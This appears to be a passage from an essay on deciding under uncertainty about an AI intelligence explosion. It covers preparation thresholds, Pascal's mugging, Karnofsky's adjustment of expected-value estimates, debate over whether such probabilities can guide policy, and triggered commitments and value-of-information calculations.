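Outsiders can correct for this. A 2007 list of criticisms on the blog *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy, Using Democracy to Ensure Technology Benefits Us All* includes the complaint that many transhumanists give too little weight to mainstream skepticism as evidence, and names the AI researcher Ben Goertzel among those who make extreme claims. Goertzel wrote that year that a coordinated effort could bring the singularity by about 2016. His forecast was never strictly tested because nobody made that effort, but the skeptics' doubts now look more reasonable than his date.

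Skeptics copy one another too. A researcher who has worked through the growth model and thinks that shortages of computing power would stop the feedback loop provides more evidence against an explosion than a thousand researchers who have only heard that the idea is silly.

### Checks to apply

These errors are easier to see in other people, so it helps to have tests that a person can run on her own beliefs.

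- After a large change of mind, write down what you know now that you didn't know before. If the answer is nothing, list the premises that led to the new conclusion and ask whether you would sooner give one of them up.
- Estimate the plain event before you read a detailed scenario about it. If your estimate has gone up afterwards, find the fact in the scenario that raised it. A good plot isn't one.
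- Restate the claim in dull words, such as "AI companies will make ten years' worth of today's progress in one year". If your credence changes, you were responding to the word "singularity", whether it attracted you or put you off.
- Wherever you have written "when", put "if" and a probability, and see whether the rest of the argument still holds.
- Ask the people who persuaded you where they got their view, and keep asking until you reach someone who did a calculation or made an observation. Count those people instead of the believers.
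- Record your own estimate before you adjust it toward anyone else's, and tell others both numbers. They can then use your judgment without counting your friends' judgment a second time.

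## Deciding on a probability that cannot be checked

Someone who applies all of these checks may still have to act before she can find out whether the probability she assigns to an intelligence explosion is right. Often she doesn't need the exact probability, because her decision depends only on whether it is above or below a certain level.

### The preparation threshold

Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L. Preparing for it costs C and averts a share s of the loss. Preparing pays off on average if

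p × L × s > C

so p has to exceed C/(L × s). With a cost of 1, a loss of 1,000 and a tenth of the loss averted, the threshold is 1%. Someone who puts the probability at 2% expects to save 2 by spending 1, and someone who puts it at 50% expects to save 50. They disagree enormously about the danger, but both should prepare. Someone at 0.2% expects to save only 0.2, so she shouldn't. She is less than two percentage points away from the person at 2%, and they disagree about what to do.

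The p in this rule is the probability of a disaster, not of an intelligence explosion, which could also go well. Chan and colleagues write that an explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. Someone who gives an explosion a 10% chance, and a disaster a 20% chance if an explosion happens, should use 2% for p.

Each measure has its own threshold. The costs and benefits in this table are invented, and the loss is again 1,000.

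| Measure | Cost | Share of loss averted | Beats doing nothing if p is above | Beats the next cheaper measure if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Medium | 20 | 25% | 8% | 13% |
| Drastic | 200 | 50% | 40% | 72% |

The people at 2% and 50% agree on taking at least the small measure. The person at 2% should stop there, while the person at 50% should go as far as the medium measure. At 50%, the drastic measure is better than doing nothing, but it costs 180 more than the medium measure and saves only another 125.

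The share of the loss that a measure would avert is often the least well-supported number in the calculation. If the small measure averts 1% of the loss instead of 10%, the probability of disaster needed to justify it rises to 10%, and the person who puts that probability at 2% should drop it. If a measure would make the disaster worse, no probability justifies it. Two people who seem to disagree about the danger may instead disagree about whether anything would help.

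Uncertainty about p doesn't always change the decision either. Suppose someone thinks p is equally likely to be 0.2% or 3.8%. If she has to decide now, once and for all, she should act as though it were 2%, the average. Her uncertainty matters if she could learn more before committing herself, or if she can't say how plausible each figure is.

### Pascal's mugging

Disturbingly, the rule justifies preparing for a disaster of any probability above zero if the loss is large enough. In 2007 Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* turned this into a thought experiment. A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless you hand over five dollars. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, while 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is incomparably larger still.

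The trick works because the stranger can name such a number in a few seconds. A common formal rule for choosing priors gives lower probabilities to hypotheses whose shortest descriptions are longer. Adding one more arrow hardly lengthens the description, so it hardly lowers the probability, but it increases the number of victims enormously. The expected number of deaths therefore keeps growing as the threat gets bigger, and someone who maximizes expected value hands over the money.

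*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) retells the story with the philosopher Blaise Pascal as the victim. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange for his wallet. Pascal values the wallet's contents at one happy day and thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word. The expected gain is 100 happy days against a loss of one, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Every number in the deal is finite, so he can't object that infinite values lead to paradoxes, as critics of his wager on the existence of God did.

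Nearly everyone agrees that Pascal should not have given the mugger his wallet, but they disagree about why. Hanson proposed a penalty on claims of huge influence. If the fates of N people depend on one person's choice, at most one person in N can be the one who chooses, so the prior probability of being that person should be proportional to 1/N. This penalty cancels out the larger stakes, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. MacAskill uses much the same idea in his argument about the most influential people in history.

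Yudkowsky described a drawback of the penalty in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). Suppose the stranger offers to save a vast number of lives, then snaps his fingers and makes a giant silhouette appear in the sky. Someone whose prior was small enough would have to keep believing the offer was bogus, because no evidence a human could ever collect would outweigh that prior. The penalty also doesn't cover every mugging, since a stranger who threatens to torture one victim for an unimaginably long time isn't claiming influence over many people. Yudkowsky still saw no better candidate for a prior. The post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* also defends penalizing large claims, but grants that someone who does so may still take some long-shot gambles.

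Other people cap how much any outcome can be worth, or ignore probabilities below some cutoff. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that every way of handling tiny chances of enormous benefits has a consequence that is hard to accept. In their example, someone with a guaranteed benefit can trade it for a 99% chance of one a billion times as large. They can then repeat the trade, each time multiplying the probability by 0.99 and the benefit by a billion. Each trade looks like an improvement, but after 2,300 of them the chance of getting anything is below 1 in 10 billion. The person must either accept that gamble, refuse one of the trades however much it offers, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

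Pascal's mugging is a problem about minute probabilities. The person at 2% doesn't need an astronomical stake to justify the small measure, or to count future generations, because a loss of just over 500 times the measure's cost is enough. People insure their houses against fires that have well under a 1% chance of happening in a given year, and people don't usually call that Pascal's mugging. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging*, people misapply the term to any case with high stakes, whatever the probability.

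The worry still applies to individuals. A disaster may have a 5% chance of happening, while one donor's gift lowers that chance by only one in a billion. If she justifies the gift by multiplying one in a billion by trillions of future lives, her reasoning resembles Pascal's. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2020) imagines a mugger who exploits this reasoning by appealing to research on existential risk instead of magic.

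The Forum's entry compares such work with voting, where one person also has a tiny chance of changing the outcome. I think the comparison holds only when the small effects add up to something people can examine. If ten million such gifts would lower the risk by one percentage point, donors can ask whether the whole program is likely to work, whereas paying ten million muggers would produce nothing they could examine.

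### Karnofsky's adjustment

Karnofsky objected to such calculations more generally in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. Some donors wanted GiveWell to multiply rough guesses together and recommend the charity with the highest result. Karnofsky thought this rewarded ignorance, because the roughest estimates are the most likely to be extremely high, and a donor who takes them at face value has no reason to look closer.

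He compared a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would choose the second. The website BeerAdvocate handled such cases by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, which was then 3.66. The first restaurant would score 3.97 by that method, and the second 4.70.

Estimates of how much good an action does come without a count of reviews, so Karnofsky used the size of their likely error instead. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. Suppose the values of possible actions follow a bell curve, and the errors in the estimate do too. Then

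adjusted value = (prior mean/σ² + estimate/e²) ÷ (1/σ² + 1/e²)

where σ is the spread of the prior and e is the typical error of the estimate. The less certain of the two numbers gets less weight. With a prior mean of 0 and a spread of 1, this simplifies to the estimate divided by 1 + e². Take an action that someone estimates to be worth 1,000. If the typical error is 1, the adjusted value is 500. If the error is 10, it is about 10, and if the error is 1,000, it is about 0.001.

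The uncertainty in a mugger's promise is about as large as the promise itself. When the uncertainty e equals the estimate X, the adjusted value is X/(1 + X²), or slightly less than 1/X, so a larger promise is worth less. Karnofsky argued that this is a much bigger correction than saying "I'm 99.99% sure this is wrong" and multiplying by 0.0001, because the value would then still grow with the promise. He criticized Ord and his co-authors for a similar shortcut in their paper on flawed arguments, where they hedged by supposing a 90% chance that they were wrong.

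Ord replied in the comments that he agreed with adjusting rough estimates toward a prior, but that a bell curve is the wrong prior for cases like the mugger's. The choice of prior greatly affects the result. Under a bell curve with a spread of 1, the probability that an action is worth 1,000 is less than 1 in 10^200,000. Suppose instead that one action in a thousand is worth 1,000 and the rest are worth nothing. A rough estimate that is only ten times as likely for a valuable action as for a worthless one then raises the chance that the action is valuable to about 1%, and its expected value to about 10. That is ten thousand times the 0.001 from Karnofsky's formula.

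The result of 500 is also odd, because both sources make it practically impossible. It is 500 spreads from the value the prior predicts and 500 typical errors from the estimate. Anyone whose prior and estimate are this far apart should suspect that one of them is badly wrong and find out which, instead of averaging the two.

It's still a good habit to adjust raw guesses. In the preparation rule, that usually means adjusting the share averted, because the person who supplies it often favors the measure. Someone who has already used a skeptical prior to reach her value of p shouldn't discount p again. Karnofsky also recommended looking for several unrelated lines of argument. Averaging four independent estimates of 1,000, each with an error of 10, reduces the error to 5 and raises the adjusted value from about 10 to about 38.

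### The critique of the Singularity Institute

In May 2012 Karnofsky applied this reasoning to the Singularity Institute and declined to recommend it to donors. Some of its supporters had told him that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation, because the institute was trying to save humanity. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging. He also thought the institute's picture of the danger depended on many specific assumptions, and that its staff had achieved too little to show they could do the work. His main technical objection was that it had overlooked "tool" AI, which would suggest plans and leave people to decide whether to carry them out.

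Yudkowsky replied that people might be unable to judge the plans a powerful tool suggested, so calling it a tool wouldn't make it safe. Muehlhauser, who by then ran the institute, accepted much of the criticism of how it had operated and described what he was changing. Neither defended the argument from tiny probabilities. Yudkowsky said he had coined "Pascal's mugging" to name a fallacy, and that people worried about human extinction should rely on projects with at least a medium chance of working. He also thought it bad form to argue that a probability can be as small as you like, because then no facts can count against the conclusion.

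A longer reply, *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, objected that Karnofsky's examples used extreme priors. Karnofsky answered that he agreed with its title. He said that a vast possible benefit does not disqualify a charity or establish that it is a good one, and that his adjustment defeated only charities with no strong case beyond the size of the stakes. He added that ordinary good works may also have a small chance of enormous effects, since someone helped today may go on to help many others. Ignoring such effects exaggerates the advantage of speculative projects.

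Karnofsky later became much more worried about AI. Open Philanthropy gave the institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017. He could accept his old formula and still make those grants, because the formula doesn't determine how strong the evidence is.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable for governments?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to governments basing policy on such a probability, though they don't mind researchers or companies using one. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government has to justify costly restrictions to people who reasonably disagree, and that it can't do so with a number nobody can explain. They discuss human extinction caused by AI, but most of their argument also applies to an intelligence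 explosion.

They find no good basis for the probability, since there is no base rate. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact large enough to end civilization, though they have never observed one, because they understand the physics and can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

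Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good track record wouldn't help much. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never reports a figure below 1%. The second might report a one-in-a-million risk as 1%, exaggerating it ten thousandfold. But the two differ on so few events, and their scores differ by so little, that telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring rule and a trillion with another.

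This is a serious problem for anyone whose threshold is near 1%. It matters less to someone deciding between 5% and 50%, because the hidden error affects only small probabilities. They also say that scoring rules push uncertain forecasters toward the high end of their range. They explain in a note that the rules reward reporting the average of the range, while the middle value might better match what people mean by a belief. For a decision, however, the average is the right number. Someone who finds 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% equally plausible has a middle value of 0.1% but an average of about 3.4%, and 3.4% is the number to use in the preparation rule.

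One of their readers pointed out that if people would certainly deflect an approaching asteroid, its chance of hitting Earth is nearly zero, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection program. Forecasts of AI disaster are similarly ambiguous, because they may or may not assume that companies and governments will respond. A policymaker needs to know the risk with a given measure and the risk without it, and a single published probability provides neither.

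Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends numerical forecasts. She works for the forecasting website Metaculus, so she has a stake in the question. She points out that people make forecasts whether or not they use numbers, and that phrases such as "very unlikely" mean different things to different readers. Her best evidence that forecasts can help in an unusual situation is Metaculus's forecast of the Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while newspapers contradicted one another. The invasion began on 24 February. But wars have many precedents, and forecasters learned within weeks whether they were right, so this example doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's main point.

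Another of her examples helps her case more than she intended. She imagines a skeptic who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after a cyberattack that the skeptic thinks has a 1% chance of happening. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already a risk of one in 100,000. The skeptic's present estimate is therefore at least ten times too low. If the example had used "extremely unlikely" and "a bit more worrying" instead of numbers, nobody could have caught the mistake.

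The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government can't avoid relying on a probability. If a measure is worth its cost only when the risk is at least 1%, a government that rejects it because of the cost is acting as though the risk were below 1%, and it has no better evidence for that figure. Another of their readers asked how they could be confident that restricting AI development would increase the risk when they considered all such estimates unreliable. In a note to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of evidence on people who call for policies that restrict freedom. This is a reasonable political principle and a good reason to demand more evidence before banning something, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse to pay for emergency plans or better measurements, which restrict almost nobody.

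### Ranges of probability

Someone who can't defend a single number can use a range instead. Suppose she accepts any probability between 0.2% and 5%. The expected result of the small measure then ranges from a loss of 0.8 to a gain of 4, so she needs another rule to decide.

One such rule is to compare the options at whatever probability is worst for each and choose the one that comes out best. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave it a formal basis in 1989. Here the worst probability is 5% for every option, so she should take the measure. The drawback is that her choice depends only on the most alarming figure, so anyone can force action by persuading her to extend the range upward. If she took Nielsen's widest range, 0.2% to 73%, as her range for a disaster, she would have to choose the drastic measure.

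Truman Bewley, another economist, proposed leaving the status quo alone unless every probability in the range favors a change. That protects her from acting on a wild guess, but with a wide range it amounts to never preparing. Her decision also depends heavily on what the status quo is, because under the same rule she would keep the small measure if it were already in place.

### Plans that do tolerably under every view

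A group whose members disagree about the risk can look for a plan that none of them would regret too much. A member's regret is how much worse the plan does, on average, than the best plan given the probability that member assigns. The table shows this for the same measures as before and three people who put the risk at 0.2%, 10% and 50%.

| Choice | Regret at 0.2% | Regret at 10% | Regret at 50% |
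|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 9 | 105 |
| Small measure | 0.8 | 0 | 56 |
| Medium measure | 19.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Drastic measure | 199 | 159 | 55 |

The medium measure has the smallest maximum regret, 19.5. The skeptic bears most of the burden of this compromise, since she contributes to a program she considers almost worthless. The answer also depends on who is in the group. Without the person who gives a probability of 50%, the small measure is clearly the best choice, so people have a reason to argue about whose views are respectable enough to include.

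Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Better computer security may meet that standard, because it also stops ordinary criminals. But the standard is too strict as a general rule. It would rule out fire insurance, which isn't worth buying if the risk of fire is negligible, and any measure whose only benefit is averting an AI disaster.

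### Commitments that depend on evidence

People who disagree now may agree on what to do if a particular event happens. Chan and colleagues recommend making preparations and activating them as evidence emerges, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking.

Suppose the risk is 5%. Taking the medium measure immediately costs 20 and saves 12.5 on average, so it isn't worthwhile. Now suppose a warning sign would appear 80% of the time if a disaster were coming and 10% of the time if it weren't. A government that acts only after seeing the sign has a 13.5% chance of paying for the measure, so its expected cost is 2.7. It still saves 10 on average, for a net gain of 7.3.

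That gain has to cover the cost of keeping the plan ready, and about 70% of the activations would be false alarms. The plan may also start too late, since observers might not be able to confirm an acceleration until progress was many times faster. If the delay means the measure averts a tenth of the loss instead of a quarter, the net gain falls to 1.3, less than the 4 she could expect from taking the small measure now.

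Some preparations have to start before any sign appears. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. A government could also use badly designed emergency powers to slow every AI company except one it favors. Companies could learn to stay just below the threshold that activates the plan, so the plan needs more than one sign and someone independent to check them.

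### Paying for information

A better estimate is worth paying for only if it might change the decision. Suppose the medium measure, with its threshold of 8%, is the only one available, and a policymaker who estimates the probability at 5% plans to reject it. A study has a one in five chance of raising her estimate to 17%, and otherwise lowers it to 2%. If her estimate rises, she takes the measure and gains 22.5 on average, so she should be willing to pay up to a fifth of that, or 4.5, for the study. A study that could move her estimate only between 3% and 7% is worthless for this decision, because she would reject the measure whatever it found.

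Most of the useful information about an intelligence explosion is inside AI companies, so Chan and colleagues want governments to consider placing independent inspectors there, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear power plants, in addition to requiring reports. Inspections would take up staff time and make the companies give up some secrecy, and governments would have to hire people who can tell a real speed-up from a statistic that only suggests one.

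Waiting for the results can also make a measure less effective. If the medium measure would avert only 15% of the loss if it started after the study, the study is worth about 1.1 instead of 4.5. A government can limit this effect by starting the slowest preparations while it collects the data, and by setting a date to decide with whatever it has learned by then.
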